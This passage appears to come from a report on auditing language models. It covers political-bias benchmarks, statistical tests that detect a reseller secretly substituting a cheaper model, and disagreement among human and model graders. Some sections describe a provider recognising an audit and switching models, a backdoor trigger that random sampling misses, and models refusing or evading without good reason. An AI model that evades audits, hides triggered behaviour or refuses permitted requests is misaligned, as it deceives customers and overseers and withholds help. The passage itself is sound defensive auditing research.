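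The choice of grader seems to matter less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs they both graded for even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as unequal treatment.

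OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead grades replies one at a time. It uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 checked each reply for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason.

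OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions made the models less neutral than charged conservative ones did. The five versions make that comparison possible, but a grader that sees one reply at a time cannot detect that a model adds caveats to one party's proposals more often than to the other's.

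OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. This figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most conversations are about something else. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

### Political tests in 2026

Later Claude models have stayed near the top of Anthropic's scale. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports scores of 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. An Anthropic system card reports that Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing views in political discussions.

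A stricter test found much more unevenness in models from several developers. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 50 pairs of comparable topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asked models to argue for and against each topic. GPT-5.5 listed harms under ten headings when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

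A judge model compared the two replies in each pair, looking for 38 techniques such as selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. It also rated each reply's helpfulness separately. The table shows both scores and the results of a rerun of Anthropic's test.

| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
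| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 looks even-handed on one test and quite slanted on the other, but the two results are compatible. A model can give both sides similar help while attaching more warnings to one. A judge checking for 38 techniques will also find more differences. Anthropic noted that on its own test, too, models are less likely to count as even-handed as the number of criteria grows.

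A model can also look balanced by being equally evasive with everyone, so Phan and colleagues measure helpfulness too. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, tone and framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell by about as much. Their helpfulness score averages all the replies instead of comparing the two sides, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score about the same as one that half-helped both.

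These tests mostly concern American politics in English. *Poli-Bias* (2026) covers international conflicts by changing the countries in legally equivalent scenarios. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the premise of a scenario for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. The Qwen models' responses to control pairs differed about as much as other models' did, so general inconsistency does not explain the result. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's criteria to prompts in several languages and finds that a model's neutrality changes with the language, so a good score in English may not hold in other languages.

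### Comparing two samples of text

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution, so it is more general than a paired-prompt audit, which examines one chosen feature. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed such a test for customers who use an open model through another company's service. The company might save money by quantising the model (storing its weights less precisely), or change it in other ways without telling anyone. The customer can compare a sample of replies from the service with a sample from a trusted copy of the model.

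The comparison needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two replies are. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average similarity within sample P + average similarity within sample Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

If both samples come from the same model, replies from different samples should be about as similar as replies from the same sample, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token.

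Suppose the trusted copy returns "buy the Orion" and "buy the Vega", and the service returns "get the Orion" twice. If each word is a token, the two trusted replies match in two of three positions, and the two service replies match in all three. A trusted reply and a service reply match in half the positions on average. The MMD is 2/3 + 1 − 2 × 1/2, or about 0.67.

To find out whether chance could produce the MMD between two samples of replies, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the samples many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Four replies are far too few for this test, because there are only three ways to split them into two pairs.

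The kernel determines which differences count. If it scores a pair of replies 1 when both recommend the same brand and 0 otherwise, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' shares for each brand. For example, if a trusted model recommends four brands 25% of the time each and a suspect model recommends them 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of the time, the MMD is 0.03. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this type to compare which tools two models choose. Such a kernel ignores wording, which makes the test more sensitive to the chosen feature but unable to detect other differences.

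Gao and colleagues tested the Hamming version on continuations of Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. Its median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models, but much lower against a milder reduction in precision. It also detected a model with extra training on computer code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code. The test might therefore flag a steered model even if none of the prompts were about the steered topic, but it would also flag harmless extra training.

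In the summer of 2024, researchers applied the test to 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models from nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit. It flagged 11 as different from Meta's originals. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. The Perplexity version's replies were less varied, which some customers might not mind. On coding problems, MMD correlated positively but only moderately with the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39).

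### Detecting a substituted model

A company can also charge for one model and run a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They used a fingerprinting tool, which sends chosen questions and identifies the model whose known answers are closest to the replies. Of 24 model versions for sale, 11 failed this check. One reseller's GPT-4o mini, for example, looked more like a small Qwen model.

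They also ran both methods on services whose models they knew. The two-sample test raised false alarms in 4.67% of trials and missed 18.67% of substitutions, while fingerprinting raised false alarms in 3% and missed 5%. Passing the test on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee that a service will match the official model on another. On competition mathematics, the two-sample test found no significant difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Flash and any of the resellers' versions, but on medical exam questions, the official version got 84% right and the resellers' versions about 37%.

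A dishonest company might recognise an audit and switch to the model it advertises until the audit ends. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that makes this harder by sending each prompt only once, as an ordinary customer would. The auditor generates about 100 replies to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then uses the copy's token probabilities to rank the service's reply among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely. Unlike the Hamming test, which needs only text, this test requires access to those probabilities, as *DiFR* (2025) points out.

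Honest companies also run the same model differently. They choose their own sampling settings, penalties for repetition and default instructions, so replies from an honest service may not match those from the auditor's copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this while looking for companies that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It works in three steps:

1. Measure how surprising each reply is to the trusted copy, compared with what the copy would expect of its own replies:

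   z = (surprise of the reply − expected surprise) / standard deviation

2. Adjust the copy's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, until the scores for the whole batch centre on zero. This absorbs most differences in settings, because they affect all the replies.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce.

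If a reply's expected surprise is 60 with a standard deviation of 8, and its actual surprise is 92, it scores 4 and counts as suspicious.

The method's developers tested it on 26 honest services, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each. With 200 requests, of which about 20 went to a substitute, the method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Adapted versions of the Hamming and rank tests had zero power in the two settings where the developers compared them. The new method still missed some substitutions completely. Its power was zero when an older Qwen model, run on the Qwen developer's own platform, answered 10% of ordinary user requests, but 69% when the same model came from another provider. Detection therefore depends on how a company runs the substitute as well as on which model it is.

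*KBF* (2026) looks instead at which facts a model can recall near the limits of its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine services. With only 16 genuine services tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

All these tests check whether a service runs the model it advertises, not whether the model is good. If the developer's original model favours one brand of laptop, a faithful copy will favour it too and still pass the tests.

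### Slants nobody thought to look for

An auditor will find favouritism towards a brand only if they think to count brands. A paired-prompt audit about political parties would miss it, and so would an audit of brands if the model favoured one only when the user mentioned being a student. Testing many features increases the chance of including the right one but raises more false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lowering the level to 0.25% per test cuts that chance to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 2,080 replies per group instead of 1,090 to detect a rise from 20% to 25%.

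Random samples are also poor at finding rare triggers. Suppose a model normally recommends a brand 20% of the time but always recommends it when a trigger is present, and 1% of requests contain the trigger. The overall rate rises only to 20.8%, and detecting that increase takes about 39,800 replies per group. An auditor who knew the trigger could send ten requests containing it and see the brand recommended in every reply.

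If only one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 1,090 requests has about a 1% chance of including one. The auditor would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance, and even then a single recommendation would not look suspicious. A scanner that searches for the trigger is more likely to find this kind of backdoor.

### Differences that are not faults

A significant difference between two sets of replies shows that more than chance is involved, but the difference may have a good explanation. A model might recommend one laptop more often than it did last year because the laptop has become cheaper. A test with a large enough sample will also detect differences too small to matter, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference would be a problem.

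Paired prompts can penalize accurate answers when the two sides do not deserve equal treatment. Suppose a user asks in one prompt what research supports the claim that childhood vaccines cause autism, and in the other what research supports the claim that they do not. An accurate model would explain in the first reply that large studies have found no link, and cite those studies in the second. A grader looking for similar strength of evidence could mark this pair as uneven and give a better score to a model that misleads the user by making the two cases look equally strong.

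Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic and to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. Someone has to decide which topics lack that consensus. Phan and colleagues trained a model towards the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning reply, and they acknowledge that the midpoint is not necessarily the consensus position. If one reply is more extreme or less accurate, the midpoint moves towards it.

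Asking people whether replies seem biased does not solve this. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in language models' answers on contentious topics. This agreement is good evidence that the answers sound left-leaning, but an answer can lean towards one party's position because the evidence supports it. The auditor must separate these cases from unfair ones before treating a gap as a fault, and Republicans and Democrats may well sort them differently.

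## When qualified people disagree about the right answer

Experts can disagree about an answer even when they have the same marking scheme and official solution. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that three qualified examiners scored one answer from a mock Thai bar exam 1, 7 and 8 out of ten. Three judge models scored it 5.5, 5.5 and 6.

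The question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the official gazette had not yet published it. Two of the old directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the official solution, the seller can still demand payment from the company, because a section of the civil code protects outsiders who act in good faith. The candidate reached the right conclusion on this part and a second part, but never cited that section.

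Under the Bar Council's marking scheme, an answer with the right conclusion gets 0 to 1 points if its reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable" and 7 to 8 if it is "good". The scheme does not specify which category applies when an answer does not name the decisive section. Examiner A considered the candidate's reasoning unusable. Examiners B and C considered it good because the candidate had discussed good faith, though without naming the section. The three judge models rated it "acceptable". All six noticed the omission, so they disagreed only about how much it mattered.

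### How typical the disputed answer is

Fifty participants sat the exam, and each answered three questions. Forty-two were law students or practitioners preparing for the bar, and eight were language models. The examiners, who had written the questions and official solutions, all marked the same 15 answers from five participants. They did not practise together on sample answers first, though doing so might have reduced their disagreement. Twenty-six judge models then marked the 15 answers using the same materials as the examiners.

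The table shows the agreement among the examiners and among the three judge models that the researchers studied most closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). The measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance.

| Answers | Examiners | Judge models |
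|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 5 on company directors | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| 10 on the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 12, leaving out three disputed ones | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The answer with marks of 1, 7 and 8 is therefore an extreme case. The examiners' overall agreement is low mainly because of three answers that omitted the same section. A gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed almost as well as the models did. All these figures are rough because the sample is so small. The 95% interval for the examiners' overall agreement runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

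Experts in other fields can disagree more broadly. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent each of 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

Of the 26 judge models, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of at least 5 points, and three averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near A's view, with an average of 2.3, but it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The researchers conclude that the models reproduce the majority view and miss the minority one. Hardly any model was as strict as A, but it is less clear that the models shared the majority's view. Eight of the 22 averaged between 5 and 6, the range for "acceptable" reasoning, while B and C averaged 6.7 and 7.2. The majority was also only two people.

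Judge models are usually chosen by how closely their marks match the examiners' average, which would make this worse. The average of 1, 7 and 8 is 5.3, so a judge that gives 5.5 looks very accurate even though it matches none of the examiners' marks. A judge that marked like A would look the least accurate. If the judges that passed this test agreed closely with each other, an auditor could then think the answer was uncontroversial.

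### Four reasons for disagreement

Suppose a model advises the man whose girlfriend is buying a house that he should pay half the deposit. Ten people rate the reply. Six accept it and four reject it, but the four might have very different reasons.

| Source of disagreement | Why four people rejected the reply | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | They overlooked a sentence saying that the couple have a written agreement | A second reading |
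| Ambiguous instructions | They took "acceptable" to mean "complete", while the others took it to mean "free of errors" | Clearer instructions |
| Different values | They think nobody should pay towards a house that they do not own | Perhaps nothing |
| An open factual question | They expect house prices to fall before the wedding | Evidence that does not exist yet |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two kinds of unclear instructions. Some give too little context to show what the speaker meant, and others rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

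A majority vote records "acceptable" in all four cases and treats the four rejections as noise. This makes sense if the raters were careless, because adding raters makes it less likely that independent mistakes will decide the vote.

When raters disagree because they hold different values, adding more of them only makes the result of the vote more predictable. If 60% of qualified people accept the reply, a majority of 25 randomly chosen raters will accept it about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The other 40% still object, and the larger vote is not evidence that they are mistaken. If raters disagree because the instructions are ambiguous, the vote shows which reading is more common, and if they disagree about an open factual question, it shows which guess is more popular.

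An auditor can partly separate these cases by asking some raters again. A rating that changes on a second reading was probably careless, and a disagreement that disappears under clearer instructions probably came from the wording. If raters still disagree after both checks, their reasons may show whether they differ over values or facts.

The Thai dispute looks like a case of ambiguous instructions. Examiner A was equally strict with all three answers, so carelessness is unlikely. One more sentence in the marking scheme could settle the dispute, but examiners might disagree about what it should say, since some may care more than others whether a lawyer can name the law.

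Researchers use the term "human label variation" for differences between raters that are not mistakes. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite the linguist Barbara Plank, who argued in 2022 that these differences are information worth keeping.

### When one rater finds two ratings reasonable

A single rater may also consider more than one rating correct when the criteria have several valid interpretations. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most rating tasks don't capture it because they use forced choice, which makes the rater pick exactly one option. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

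Forcing people to choose one answer can make those who agree look as if they disagree. Suppose two groups of 100 people rate whether a reply is acceptable. In both groups, 40 people think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 think either is. When they have to choose, those who accept either answer all say "yes" in the first group, perhaps because they give the model the benefit of the doubt, and all say "no" in the second, perhaps because they prefer to be safe. The last row of the table is for a judge model that rated the reply 100 times.

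| Raters | Only yes | Only no | Either | Say yes if forced to choose | Consider yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Second group | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Judge model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The two groups hold the same views, with 80 people in each who consider "yes" reasonable and 60 who consider "no" reasonable. Even so, a majority vote would accept the reply in the first group and reject it in the second.

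The reverse can also happen. Under forced choice, the judge model matches the second group perfectly, but it never considers both answers reasonable, as 40 of the people do. The number of people who say yes is

yes votes = only yes + t × either

where t is the share of undecided people who choose yes. The auditor sees only the total, and many combinations of the other three numbers produce the same one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, show that when a task leaves out options such as "maybe", infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices.

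This matters when an auditor uses human ratings to choose a judge. Suppose the auditor has forced choices from the second group and wants to block replies that fewer than half of people consider acceptable. The judge in the table looks perfect but would block this reply, which 80% of people consider acceptable. Another judge might share the group's views exactly but say yes when undecided. It would correctly allow the reply but look much worse, because it would give 80 yes votes against the group's 40.

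Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing response sets instead. For each option, the auditor calculates the share of people and the share of the judge's runs that include it, and adds up the squared differences:

distance = (yes share, judge − yes share, people)² + (no share, judge − no share, people)²

For the judge in the table, this distance is (0.4 − 0.8)² + (0.6 − 0.6)², or 0.16. For the judge that shares the group's views, it is 0. The auditor then averages the distance over all the replies in the test.

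### How much worse the chosen judge can be

Guerdan and colleagues tested both approaches on 11 rating tasks covering qualities such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They picked judges by different measures of agreement with people, then checked how well each judge filtered out bad outputs and estimated how common a quality was.

In the final version, with nine commercial models as candidates, the usual method picked a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one picked with response sets. The first version reported up to 34%, from five models on a single collection of online comments rated for toxicity. Both figures are worst cases, and on some tasks the usual method picked the best judge.

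The ranking of judges could change a good deal depending on how they were measured. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement with forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of fluent summaries most accurately. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. These models are old, but newer judges can also differ from people in how they choose when undecided.

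The main weakness of the experiment is that the existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets. They assumed a fixed chance that someone who picked the negative option, such as "not fluent", would also have considered the positive one reasonable, and repeated the analysis with different values. They took the range of values from the judge models, which they could ask both for a forced choice and for all reasonable options. For fluency, this chance ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. The results show how serious the problem could be, but not how people actually choose when undecided.

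The remedies are fairly easy to apply. The simplest is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. If an auditor already has many forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for a small part of the data can be enough. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as knowing exactly how raters chose when undecided. If only forced choices are available, comparing the full spread of votes is usually better than comparing majority verdicts. Response sets take raters more effort, though, and the method does not cover continuous scores, such as a mark between 1 and 100.

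Corrections to a judge's pass rate have the same problem when they treat human labels as settled, because the labels may partly reflect how people chose when they were undecided.

### Twenty-five opinions on each reply

Most collections of human ratings have too few ratings per reply, often only about three, to show how opinion divides. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues took 50 of the paper's open-ended prompts and had 25 people rate each of 15 replies per prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. They also had 25 people compare each of ten pairs of replies per prompt. This produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The raters often disagreed about which reply was better, and some pairs split them almost evenly.

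Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human preference with scores from judge models and reward models. A reward model scores replies during training so that another model can learn to write the kind people prefer. They also tried a much simpler score based on how predictable a language model found each reply. The table shows some of the rank correlations, which are 1 if two methods put the pairs in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

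| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | 300 pairs most often rated similar in quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Prometheus as judge, helpful, harmless and honest | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B reward model, version 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Predictability to Tulu 3 70B | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The correlations also fell on pairs that people disagreed about. For the Tulu reward model, the correlation was 0.17 on the 325 most disputed pairs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges and reward models match human opinion less well when replies are similarly good or when people disagree.

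The drop is weaker evidence than it looks. When two replies are similar in quality or divide people evenly, the average preference is close to neutral. Human scores for such pairs therefore vary less, which leaves less for any measure to predict and makes chance differences between raters matter more. If restricting the test to these pairs halved the spread of human scores, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.21 even if the reward model's errors stayed the same size. The low correlations on the full set are more worrying. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.24 was well below that of the simple predictability measure, although GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer judges may do better.

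An auditor needs more than an accurate prediction of the average rating, because the average can hide disagreement. A reply averages 3 if every rater gives it 3, and also if half give it 1 and half give it 5. A judge that predicts 3 for both replies is accurate about the average but doesn't show the auditor that the second is controversial.

Jiang and colleagues' other main finding is that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests, which suggests that an auditor's panel of different models would not reproduce the range of human opinion. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the evidence for this similarity is weaker than it seems. Jiang and colleagues compared replies to the same prompt against a baseline of replies to unrelated prompts, which had a median similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer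 and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

Some convergence remained, since pairs of replies to the same prompt scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. In a newer set of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% used a river. People are fond of that metaphor too, and neither team has a matching set of human replies, so it is unclear whether the models are less varied than people. The criticism does not concern the human ratings, and it does not settle whether models that write different metaphors would give different verdicts as judges. The judges in the Thai study mostly gave the same verdicts.

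### What to report when the ratings stay divided

Clearer instructions and a second reading will not remove every disagreement, so the auditor needs a rule for combining conflicting ratings. Suppose a reply tells the man to pay half the deposit now and leave the question of ownership until after the wedding. In this example, which uses invented numbers, 50 family lawyers and 50 relationship counsellors rate the reply, marking every verdict they consider reasonable.

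| Raters | Only acceptable | Only unacceptable | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Counsellors | 30 | 6 | 14 |
| All | 40 | 36 | 24 |

The next table shows what an auditor would report under five different rules.

| Rule | Report on this reply |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, with the undecided split evenly | Acceptable, by 52 votes to 48 |
| Whole distribution | 40% acceptable, 36% unacceptable, 24% either |
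| Named groups | Reasonable to 40% of lawyers and 88% of counsellors |
| Reasonable set, if at least half of the raters allow the reply | Pass, since 64% allow it |
| Accountable body | For example, "Fail, because it does not warn him that he may own no share" |

**Keeping the whole distribution** of ratings preserves the most information. A developer who wants to avoid upsetting anyone and a researcher who wants to study disagreement can both use the same record. The main practical drawback is that it needs many raters. With 25 raters and an even split, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points takes about 385. A distribution also mixes careless ratings with considered ones, and a filter still has to either allow or block the reply.

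**Reporting results by named group** shows who would object. The overall figure of 64% hides that most lawyers reject the reply, which the man would probably want to know before paying. The overall figure also depends on whom the auditor recruits. If the panel had 80 lawyers and 20 counsellors, and each group's views stayed the same, only 49.6% would allow the reply and it would fail the test it now passes.

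But somebody has to choose the groups, and people within a group differ too. Ten of the 50 lawyers had no objection to the reply. Jiang and colleagues note that much research on serving people with different values sorts them by categories such as demographics or culture. They argue for modelling individuals instead, to avoid stereotypes. Modelling individuals would require many ratings from each person.

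**Accepting anything within a reasonable set** suits open-ended tasks best, because it does not penalise a model for choosing one defensible answer over another. The difficulty is choosing the threshold for what counts as reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues call this a policy decision, and note that the creators of the toxicity collection used 50%. A low threshold protects minority views but also lets in mistakes. Suppose everyone considers a reply unacceptable, but each rater has a 5% chance of marking it acceptable by accident. If two votes out of 25 were enough, the reply would pass 36% of the time.

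A small panel may also miss a reasonable view. The three Thai examiners gave marks of 1, 7 and 8, so a set based on their marks would exclude the judge models' 5.5, even though the marking scheme has a category for "acceptable" reasoning. The rule also cannot catch a tampered model that always recommends the same laptop when several are equally good, because every recommendation is within the set.

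**Letting an accountable body decide** sets one standard for everyone. Exam candidates need a pass or a fail, and it seems unfair for the result to depend on which examiner marks the paper. The Thai Bar Council could rule on how many points to deduct for a missing section. Like the author of a rubric, such a body imposes its own view of a good answer, but if it publishes its reasons and hears appeals, people at least know whom to challenge.

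The objection to a ruling is that it can make a disputed view look like the correct one. If the Bar Council adopted A's view, every judge that agreed with B and C would count as inaccurate, even though the answers had not changed. The body should therefore publish the split in opinion along with its decision. A ruling also cannot settle an open factual question, such as whether house prices will fall, so a decision that depends on one needs a review date.
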